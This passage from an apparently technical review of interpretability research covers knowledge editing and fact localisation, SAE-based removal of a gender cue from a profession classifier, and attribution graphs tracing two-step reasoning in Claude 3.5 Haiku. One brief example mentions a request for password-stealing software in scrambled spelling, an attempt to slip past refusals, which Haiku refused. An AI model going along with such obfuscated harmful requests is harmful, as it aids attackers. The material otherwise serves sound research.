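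If overriding is common, a successful edit is poor evidence about where a model stored the fact. Many studies check a localisation by changing the part it identifies and seeing whether the behaviour changes. That check is informative only if the same change fails, or works less well, in other parts of the model.

### Replacing a fact and deleting one

To replace a fact, an editor can simply override the old information, as long as the model reliably gives the new answer. To delete a fact, the editor also has to remove the old information, because researchers have found that deleted facts can sometimes be recovered.

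Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localisation does help if it finds the right mechanism. They build on earlier work that divides factual recall into two stages. In the lookup stage, MLPs in the earlier layers add information about the subject to the model's activations. In the extraction stage, attention heads and later MLPs pick out the requested attribute and turn it into an answer. Methods that score parts by their effect on the output, such as causal tracing, may favour extraction because that stage produces the answer. An edit there can change the answer to one kind of question but leave the fact in the activations, so the model can still use it to answer another kind.

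The researchers tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using CounterFact and a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports. To find the lookup stage for the athletes, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models, so they treated the MLPs in these layers as the lookup mechanism.

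CounterFact's answers are too varied for such probes, so Guo and colleagues used path patching, which corrupts only one connection between two parts of a model. They first found the heads and MLPs that directly affect the answer and treated these as the extraction mechanism. They then looked for the MLPs with the largest effect through that mechanism. Both methods score a part by its contribution to an intermediate step, whereas causal tracing scores it by its effect on the final answer.

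They then fine-tuned only the selected parts, with gradient descent on a sum of three losses:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{edit} + \lambda_2 L_{retain} + \lambda_3 L_{text}$$

The first loss trains the model on the edit, the second trains it to answer correctly about other facts, and the third maintains its performance on ordinary text. For comparison, other runs trained the parts chosen by causal tracing, the parts chosen by attribution patching (a fast gradient approximation of activation patching), or a random selection with the same number of weights. Two more runs trained all the MLPs or the whole model.

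### Results for deletion

In the deletion task, the model had to forget which sport each basketball player in the dataset plays. The edit loss penalised the probability of the right sport. Guo and colleagues didn't push that probability down without limit, because a model that had never learned the fact wouldn't give the right answer an extremely low probability. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training. Lower is better in the two basketball columns.

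| Parts trained | Basketball, original prompt | Other athletes | Basketball, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Lookup mechanism | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Random parts | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

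After edits guided by attribution patching, the model still picked the right sport in 76.7% of multiple-choice questions, although the edits had appeared to delete the facts perfectly when the questions were in another format. Training the lookup mechanism instead reduced this to 11.0% and harmed general ability slightly less than training the whole model did.

The comparison with the whole model needs no localisation and reached 19.6%, so most of the lookup mechanism's lead over causal tracing comes from how poorly causal tracing did. With four sports to choose from, a model that had lost the information would guess right about a quarter of the time. The lower score of 11.0% suggests that the training taught the model to avoid the answer "basketball". It could learn to do that for every question, since every deleted fact in this task had the same answer.

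### Results for replacement

To test replacement, Guo and colleagues edited in a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. On the prompt used in training, the edits worked about equally well whichever parts were chosen. On multiple-choice questions, only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully, and their accuracy exceeded that of edits to other parts by more than 40%. This advantage almost disappeared in an easier task, which assigned golf to every athlete in one sport.

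On CounterFact, edits to the lookup mechanism again did best on multiple-choice questions and affected neighbouring facts least. They also did best on paraphrases, except when the researchers made 64 edits in four successive groups, where training random parts of the model did better.

The researchers then tested whether the edited models still contained the old facts about athletes. They retrained each model on the original answers for half of the athletes and questioned it about the other half. One athlete's sport can't be inferred from another's, so any recovery had to come from information that the edit had left behind. Up to 63% of the original answers came back after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the lookup mechanism.

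These figures are stronger evidence against causal tracing than for the lookup mechanism. In the appendix, training the whole model, all the MLPs or random parts gave results that Guo and colleagues call competitive with editing the lookup mechanism. On CounterFact, no more than 7% of the answers returned after any edit, so the test could hardly separate the methods.

The probes give more direct evidence of overriding. After edits guided by causal tracing, probes trained on other athletes could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy, even though the model now output the new one. After edits to the lookup mechanism, the probes found the old sport less often and the new one in earlier layers. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model or all the MLPs did about as well. The model doesn't necessarily use a fact that probes can read, but together with the retraining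 results, this suggests that an edit can change the answer in later layers and leave the original fact largely intact in earlier ones.

### How far this answers the objection

The explanation that output-based methods pick extraction parts fits attribution patching better than causal tracing. For 16 CounterFact edits, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and 9.1% of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing selected 30% of the extraction weights and 36.4% of the lookup weights. Since causal tracing included a good part of the lookup mechanism, its poor results must have some further cause, perhaps that it left out the rest.

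Guo and colleagues present their work as qualifying the earlier negative result, and the two are compatible. Both found causal tracing a poor guide to where to edit. Guo and colleagues often found that editing the parts it chose was no better than updating the whole model. They add a localisation that holds for a whole class of facts and takes a good deal of manual analysis to find. They didn't test whether locating each fact separately would improve its edit, the question that the experiments on GPT-J addressed.

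The lookup layers are also close to those that MEMIT edits in GPT-J. The models differ, so this may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the location of the lookup would explain why editing the early-to-middle layers generally works well, even though tracing an individual fact doesn't help in choosing among them.

### Tracing and editing in diffusion models

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and compared them with ordinary models of similar size. On average, the largest early effects again appeared in the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token, but they were weaker than in the ordinary models, even for facts that both kinds of model recalled with similar confidence.

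Gradient-based attribution and ablation picked out nearly the same layers as tracing, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. To test whether editing worked best in those layers, Park and Jo moved a window of four layers through each model, edited facts at every position with an adapted version of MEMIT, and ranked the positions by success. In LLaDA, editing success closely matched the tracing scores, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the tracing scores fell after the early-to-middle layers, but editing success followed a different pattern.

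The 0.98 correlation is consistent with the near-zero correlations in GPT-J because it compares layers, after averaging over facts, while the GPT-J correlations compare facts at the same layer. In LLaDA, average traces can point to good layers for the model as a whole. In Dream they were less reliable, even though several attribution methods agreed with one another. An engineer cannot tell from the trace alone whether it is reliable for her model. Park and Jo chose the layers for their remaining experiments by measuring edits directly.

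Tracing more reliably identified which token to edit. In both diffusion models, edits worked best at the last subject token, still worked well at the first, and were much less effective at tokens after the subject. This matches what Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, although a diffusion model can process text in both directions, so one might have expected the information to be stored elsewhere.

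### The right place and the wrong edit

The same experiments show that an edit can fail even when its location is well chosen. Park and Jo grouped facts by the number of tokens in the new answer and measured how often the edited model produced that answer.

| Tokens in the answer | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 99% | 88% |
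| 3 | 92% | 33% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 95% | 34% |

LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 did only slightly worse as answers grew longer, but the diffusion models failed on most four-token answers. The problem had not shown up on CounterFact because nearly all its answers are a single token for these models.

The cause lay in how the editor computed the new value. Suppose the edit is meant to make the model output that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami. The editor computes a value that makes the model predict both "Inter" and "Miami" while both are masked. During generation, however, the model fills in one word first and then predicts the other with the first already visible, a case the editor's computation did not cover. Park and Jo tested this in LLaDA by taking edits that worked with everything masked and revealing one correct token. The model then got at least one of the remaining tokens wrong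 for between 33% and 53% of these edits.

The corrected method includes partly filled answers when searching for the new value, but edits the same layers and uses the same rule for changing the weights. Success on four-token answers rose from 27% to 73% in LLaDA and from 34% to 80% in Dream. The mistake was in the value written to those layers, though someone who saw only the failed edits might have blamed the choice of layer.

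### Using attribution after an edit

Tracing looks at the model before anyone has changed it. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, instead applied attribution to models that had already been edited, to find out which parts carry the new answer. They calculated how much each attention or MLP output $c$ raises the log-probability of a word $y$ when the model adds it to the running sum $h$:

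$$C_c(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

Subtracting the original model's score from the score after the edit shows what the edit changed. Cao and colleagues did this in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B for ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and an editor that puts the new fact in the prompt. They used about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method. In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLPs together suppressed the old one.

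ROME changes an MLP, which acts at the subject's name. Attention then has to carry the information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, which would explain why the largest gain appears in attention. The place where an editor writes a fact can be many layers from the place where the fact affects the answer.

The researchers used this result to decide where to steer. Their method, MEGA, collects activations from prompts that bring out the old answer and prompts that bring out the new one, and fits a linear map from the first group to the second. While the model runs, MEGA applies the map to the running sum just after attention has added its output, over a range of middle and late layers. A detector switches the steering on only for prompts that seem to concern the edited fact. MEGA builds on SAKE, a similar method that intervenes only at the last layer, so SAKE is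 the best comparison for judging how much the attribution helped.

On 120 CounterFact edits, MEGA's average over five measures was 0.96 in GPT-2 XL and 0.95 in LLaMA2-7B, compared with 0.93 and 0.91 for SAKE. ROME scored 0.62 and 0.63, mainly because it did badly on the two measures that test whether an edit survives a prompt that casts doubt on it. SAKE did well on both, so steering at more layers accounts for only 0.03 or 0.04 of MEGA's lead over ROME.

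The gain was less consistent on Popular, a dataset that tests facts implied by the edit. MEGA tied with SAKE at 0.50 in GPT-2 XL. In LLaMA2-7B it scored 0.42, ahead of SAKE's 0.39 but behind ROME's 0.50.

Cao and colleagues also tried steering in other places in GPT-2 XL, whose layers they number from 0 to 47. On CounterFact, the chosen range of layers 15 to 40 scored 0.958, and so did layers 31 to 47. Layers 0 to 25 scored only 0.598, and steering the MLP outputs in layers 15 to 40 scored 0.289. Attribution correctly ruled out the early layers and the MLPs, but it didn't identify a single best range among the later layers. On Popular, a variant that steered only the running sum scored 0.56, above the main method's 0.50. The researchers still kept the attention-based version as their main method because it best matched the attribution results.

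### Choosing a place in practice

Tracing can take longer than trying the edits, which weakens the case for using it to choose a layer. Hase and colleagues needed about eight hours on one GPU to run an editor on all 652 facts at eight layers of GPT-J, and about twelve hours to trace the same facts. Running the edits also directly measured how well editing worked at each layer.

Attribution is more useful for deciding what to try. It led editors to the last token of the subject and led MEGA away from the early layers, and both suggestions held up in tests. For deletion, analyzing the lookup stage can identify parts that the usual prompts would not distinguish from others, since several edits in the basketball experiment looked perfect on the original prompt. An engineer who has to remove a fact should therefore compare candidate locations by asking questions in other formats and checking what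 remains in the activations. The comparison should also include an edit of the whole model.

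## Removing an irrelevant cue from a text classifier

A classifier that sorts people by profession may have learned to rely on their gender, and the repair is to remove that cue and leave the rest alone. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) used attribution to do this. In its method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a person examines the SAE latents that contribute most to a classifier's output and ablates those irrelevant to the task. The original experiment is dated, since its language model, Pythia-70M, has only 70 million parameters, but researchers still use versions of the experiment as a benchmark.

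### Biographies in which gender and profession coincide

The texts came from Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained the classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could get every training example right by using gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

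The classifier was a logistic regression fitted to activations from Pythia-70M, taken at the end of the second-to-last layer and averaged over all the tokens in each biography. The language model's weights stayed fixed.

On the balanced set the classifier named the right profession for 61.9% of the biographies. If "professor" counts as a guess of "male" and "nurse" as a guess of "female", its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Let $a$ be its accuracy on people who fit the training pattern and $c$ its accuracy on those who don't, the male nurses and female professors. When such a person gets the wrong profession, the answer matches their gender, so the two percentages are

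$$P = \frac{a + c}{2}, \qquad G = \frac{a + (1 - c)}{2}$$

Solving these gives $a = 99.3\%$ and $c = 24.5\%$. The classifier was almost perfect on people who fitted the pattern, but it misclassified about three quarters of the rest.

### From attribution to ablation

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the running sum at every layer. They scored each latent by how much the classifier's loss would change if the latent were set to zero, which they estimated with integrated gradients. They summed the scores over each biography's tokens and averaged the sums over biographies. Sixty-seven latents passed their threshold.

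The researchers then inspected these 67 latents by hand, looking at the passages in a general text collection where each was most active and the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. One latent responds to female-related words in biographies of women and makes words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. They kept another that responds to "RN" and "nurse". Many of the others detect gendered pronouns or names. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the task and set those to zero whenever the model ran.

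The optional last step refits the logistic regression on the same biased biographies, with the 55 latents still set to zero. The whole procedure uses no labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors.

The table gives percentages on the balanced set. For gender, 50 is best. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
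|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Ablating 55 neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

By the same calculation as before, the ablation raised accuracy from 24.5% to 84.5% on people who broke the pattern and lowered it from 99.3% to 92.5% on people who fitted it. With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, except on the group with the lowest accuracy.

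Retraining helped, which is a little surprising because using gender still helped fit the training set. If much of the cue had remained in the activations, the retrained classifier could have learned to use it again. Instead, the gender figure moved closer to 50.

The comparison with neurons is not clear-cut. Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons, so they used the balanced set's gender labels to choose the 55, an advantage that SHIFT did not have. But 55 neurons usually account for much less of a model's behaviour than 55 latents. In the same researchers' work on subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 latents and SAE error terms explained most of the behaviour, while around 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. Ablating more neurons might have removed more of the cue, but perhaps also more of the information about professions.

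### Why an auditor would want this test

Audits for discrimination, such as fair-lending tests, often compare a model's decisions about different groups. This requires people who differ in a protected trait, such as gender, but are alike in the relevant one, such as profession. The biased set has no such people because every nurse in it is a woman, so a classifier that relies on gender and one that relies on profession can give the same answer on every biography. Attribution can still distinguish the two classifiers because it scores the intermediate computations that lead to their answers.

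Labels such as "female names" are interpretations of the high-scoring latents, and the ablation tests whether the latents do what those labels suggest. If they carry the gender cue, removing them should make the classifier rely less on gender.

An auditor without balanced data can run only part of this test. She can check whether the classifier becomes less certain on the biased biographies after the ablation, which would be evidence that it used those latents. To measure how much the classifier still relies on gender, she would need a balanced set, as Marks and colleagues did. A small sample of male nurses and female professors would probably be enough, even if there are too few to train on.

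### Judging the latents

The method depends on a person to decide which latents are irrelevant. In this experiment the person chose well. When Marks and colleagues instead ablated the 55 latents with the largest effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, accuracy was 88.5% for profession and 54.3% for gender, almost the same as with the person's choices.

Volunteers also rated how interpretable the latents were on a scale from 0 to 100. The 30 highest-scoring latents for the biographies received an average rating of 81.5, compared with 52.8 for random latents and 36.0 for the highest-scoring neurons. The raters were machine-learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, and they judged whether a latent made sense, not whether a profession classifier should use it. A latent for words about childbirth, for example, might reflect a midwife's work or the fact that she has children. The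 raters also tended to describe latents by topic and overlook grammar, so they could miss a cue such as a pronoun.

A person can only judge the latents on the list. Gender might also be spread over many latents that each score too low to be listed, or be encoded in the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. That part made up 1 to 15% of the variance in these SAEs, and ablating latents does not remove it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with SAEs specialised in rare concepts, whose additional latents accounted for some of what a general SAE had missed. It used balanced data to choose which latents to ablate, so its results provide little evidence about how well a person would have judged the new ones.

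### Deleting the words instead

The most damaging objection is that this task doesn't require an SAE. The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* points out that the gender cue consists largely of individual words. Of the 55 ablated latents, 10 belonged to the SAE right after the embedding, which turns each token into a vector before any layer combines it with its neighbours. Ablating only these 10 gave a profession accuracy of 85.6%, and 72.3% for the worst group, close to the result for all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

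The post then drops the SAE. It deletes pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trains a new classifier on the biased set. Using activations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the classifier reaches 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the worst group, which is as good as SHIFT with retraining. With a different model, a classifier using only the embeddings reaches 92.7%.

At layer 4, which the original classifier used, deleting the words gave only 86.5%, so SHIFT with retraining was clearly better there. But an engineer who wants a fair classifier can use layer 1, and would have no reason to train 19 SAEs first.

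SHIFT has an advantage in principle, because it can reveal a cue that nobody suspected, whereas someone has to know that the cue is gender before deleting the pronouns. In this case, though, an attribution method that scored the words of the biography would probably have pointed to "she" and "he" as well. The post accepts that SHIFT may be a good method and attributes the problem to the dataset. It suggests trying SHIFT where the cue isn't a particular word, such as in a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) that prefers flattering answers to correct ones.

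*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) confirms that the professions are easy to recognise. It uses the same collection, with about 400,000 biographies and 28 professions, to study how classifiers pick up shortcuts. Each profession's vocabulary is such a strong clue that the researchers had to mislabel a quarter of the training biographies before gender became a competitive clue.

### First names and other proxies

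Even without pronouns, a biography may reveal gender through a first name or a phrase such as "mother of two". The word-deletion experiment left first names in, and the classifier still did well, so names can't have mattered much there. The classifier averages over every token in a biography, which dilutes a name that appears once or twice. On a short application form, the name would make up a larger share of the text.

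Removing every trace of a proxy can also be the wrong aim. A model may legitimately need to recognise that a name is common among women or in a particular ethnic group, but it should not infer someone's job from the name. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) therefore tests both demographic recognition and job inference when it ablates latents. It selects these latents either by attribution or by correlation with the demographic group.

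### Larger models

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the biographies test on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B has over a hundred times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They also tried CircuitLasso, a faster way to find the latents. It fits a sparse linear model that predicts the profession from one layer's latents, and a person then examines the latents with the largest coefficients. Each table cell gives profession accuracy, followed by worst-group accuracy.

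| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Training on balanced data | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

In Pythia-70M, ablation alone produced most of the improvement. In the Gemma models, it brought the gender figure down to 51.6% and 52.8%, but profession accuracy hardly improved until the researchers retrained the classifier. The altered activations evidently still contained information about professions that the old classifier could not use well. An auditor therefore has to check separately that the classifier relies less on gender and that it predicts professions accurately.

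The concept bottleneck needs no SAE. Marks and colleagues built a version that compares each biography with 20 keywords for the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a classifier on the similarities alone. SHIFT with retraining beat it by 9.8 points in Pythia-70M, 4.1 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.3 in Gemma-2-9B, but in the largest model the concept bottleneck did better for the worst group. The advantage of reading latents shrank as the models grew, at least on a task where a few keywords describe what the classifier should use.

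CircuitLasso had the highest profession accuracy, but its clearest advantage was speed. On Gemma-2-9B it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting retraining or the time a person spends reading. Yin and colleagues attribute CircuitLasso's small lead in accuracy to finer-grained manipulation of the latents, not to how it finds them.

### Automatic versions of the test

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into a test that runs without a human reader, and *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used suite of tests for SAEs, includes it under the name Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). The automatic version trains a second classifier to predict the cue, ablates the latents that contribute most to that classifier, and measures how well the original classifier then predicts the profession. It also covers Amazon reviews, where the two labels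 are the product category and the reviewer's opinion. Because the test needs labels for the cue, it can't be used to find cues that nobody has thought of.

The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the ablation wins back, without retraining:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

The three terms are the accuracies of the biased classifier after ablation, the biased classifier before ablation, and a classifier trained on balanced data. On this scale, the original SHIFT result in Pythia-70M would score 0.86, and the result for Gemma-2-2B only 0.13. Automatic selection does not do much better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured an average of 0.17 for a standard SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 10 latents ablated, and 0.35 with 500.

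Chanin's main finding is that SCR is a poor measure of SAE quality. With 500 latents ablated, the score fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that training made them worse. With 10 ablated, it still fell for two of the four SAEs in one comparison. He also built artificial activations from known directions so that he could measure directly how well an SAE had recovered them. In these tests, the scores for large ablations were negatively correlated with the SAEs' true quality. A developer therefore can't treat a higher SCR score as proof that a new SAE isolates gender better, though the results don't show that ablating gender latents fails to remove the cue. Studies such as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) continue to report the score.

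*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found that removing a concept through SAE latents was more selective than removing it through the model's own units, which agrees with the original comparison with neurons. This advantage mostly disappears when SAEs are compared with simple methods that don't use them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues at first thought SAEs were promising for spotting spurious correlations, but then got similar results from simple baselines.

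## Tracing a two-step answer through a model and changing it

SHIFT scores each latent by its effect on a classifier's output, but the scores don't show how latents affect one another, which matters when explaining how a model reached an answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised a similar sentence and gone straight from "Dallas" to "Austin".

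Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew an attribution graph in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The graph's nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the latents active on that prompt and the possible answers. An edge from one node to another shows how much the first contributes to the second.

### Replacing the MLPs

An SAE latent's contribution to a latent in a later layer is hard to calculate because it passes partly through the MLPs in between. MLPs are non-linear, so the effect depends on whatever else is active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) avoids this problem by using transcoders. A transcoder has the same kind of dictionary as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. It can then replace the MLP, which makes the path between latents much simpler.

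The method behind the Dallas graph comes from a companion paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can write to the MLP output of their own layer and of every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the activation that layer $\ell$ receives, the latents' strengths $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \sigma(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

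where $\sigma$ sets values below a threshold to zero. Models often reinforce the same concept over several layers, and a cross-layer latent can represent it once. In one example, this shortened the average path from prompt to answer from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer test model with a transcoder of 10 million latents. The replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They excluded prompts the original got wrong and the easiest ones, on which it was more than 80% confident. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million latents but a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the test model's.

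### Building the graph

A replacement that agrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, measure the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, and add that difference back as an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale activations between layers. The corrected model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that both models compute the answer in the same way.

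With these parts frozen, the direct effect of one latent on another is linear. The edge from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's strength, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from source to target, including those through attention. The edges into a latent sum to $h_t$, its total input before the threshold. Each edge is a gradient times an input. The function is linear, so this method's usual errors on curved or flat functions don't arise.

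Suppose the edge from a "Texas" latent to a "say Austin" latent has the value 3. In the corrected replacement model, the "Texas" latent then supplied 3 units of the "say Austin" latent's input on this prompt. The original model may have no such connection, and suppressing "Texas" there may have a different effect than the edge value suggests, since attention can shift in response. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that edge values are exact for direct effects but leave out a latent's influence on the attention patterns.

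Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and scale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If $\tilde{A}$ is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = \tilde{A} + \tilde{A}^2 + \tilde{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \tilde{A})^{-1} - I$$

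Researchers then drop the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, with a 20% reduction in the share of behaviour explained. Finally, a person examines the remaining latents and groups those with related meanings under labels such as "Texas".

### Swapping Texas for California

In the Dallas graph, the "Dallas" group feeds the "Texas" group, and the "capital" group feeds a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both routes lead to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku reasoned in two steps but also used a shortcut.

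They tested this in the original model by setting each group to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model answer with something other than a capital.

For the main test, the researchers built a second graph from a prompt about Oakland, in which "California" took the place of "Texas". When they suppressed the "Texas" latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, though some that were not US states needed a stronger intervention.

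Some of the evidence from such experiments is circular. The intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so its effects on latents before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the model's final output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also supports relying on the output, because the original model produces the answer "Sacramento", and a transcoder that misrepresented that model would tend to predict effects that fail to appear.

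The test is still coarse. The researchers change whole groups of latents at once, and Ameisen and colleagues usually try several layers and keep the one with the largest effect. A strong enough push might also override whatever the model was doing, as successful fact edits seem to do at almost any layer. "Sacramento" is good evidence for the Texas step only if an equally strong push on other latents doesn't produce that answer.

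### Thousands of swaps with a control

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) ran this control on Gemma-2-2B. They replaced the human reader with fixed rules that group latents by their responses to a few short test prompts. They then took one city from each of the 50 states and tried all 2,450 swaps, suppressing the latents for one state and amplifying those for another. A swap succeeded if the model's continuation contained the first token of the intended capital. For the control, they drew random latents from outside the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps for these questions and for three other kinds of two-step question.

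| Question | Swaps tried | Labelled groups | Random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8 | 0.7 |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7 | 7.6 |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9 | 1.1 |

A second control used the most influential latents in the graph, regardless of their meaning, and succeeded on 4.2% of the state swaps. Choosing latents by what they represented therefore worked far better than choosing them by influence. The researchers also let attention respond to the change, which made the test harder than if they had frozen it. This experiment is the strongest published support for reading these graphs by their labels.

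The 72.8% is a best case, though. For each pair of states, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the latents for the city, the state and the capital, kept the best, and searched for a suitable strength if the default failed. They also searched for a strength and made several attempts with the random latents, so the extra tries don't explain the gap. However, some winning combinations included the latents for the capital. If amplifying "say Sacramento" produces "Sacramento", the label is accurate, but the model may not have gone through the state. The overall success rate is therefore better evidence that the labels are accurate than that the model reasons in two steps.

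A person's labels did no better than automatic ones. When swaps were used to change the model's answer to Austin from the capitals of the other 49 states, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and groups from a human-labelled graph succeeded 38 times. Automatic labelling can therefore save time, since an experienced reader can need about two hours to analyse the graph for one prompt.

### Prompts the graphs don't explain

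Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt. Even in those cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. When they made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Predictions are therefore fairly safe for nearby latents but need to be tested by experiment for distant ones.

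Because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, they omit the most interesting step in many prompts. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a latent that marks the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

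Error terms can also hide the cause of an answer. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this. Auditors would often want to investigate unusual inputs like this one.

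By default, the graph also omits inactive latents, even if their inactivity affected the answer. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" latents that familiar names suppress. To explain why Haiku invented an answer, a researcher has to find out what suppressed these latents, but the graph doesn't show them. Ameisen and colleagues got around this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the fictitious "Michael Batkin".

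### A transcoder that skips a step

A more basic objection is that a cross-layer transcoder can reproduce a model perfectly and still misrepresent how the model reasons. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrates this on a tiny network with hand-set weights. The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first layer tests each pair, and a single neuron in the second layer checks whether both tests succeeded.

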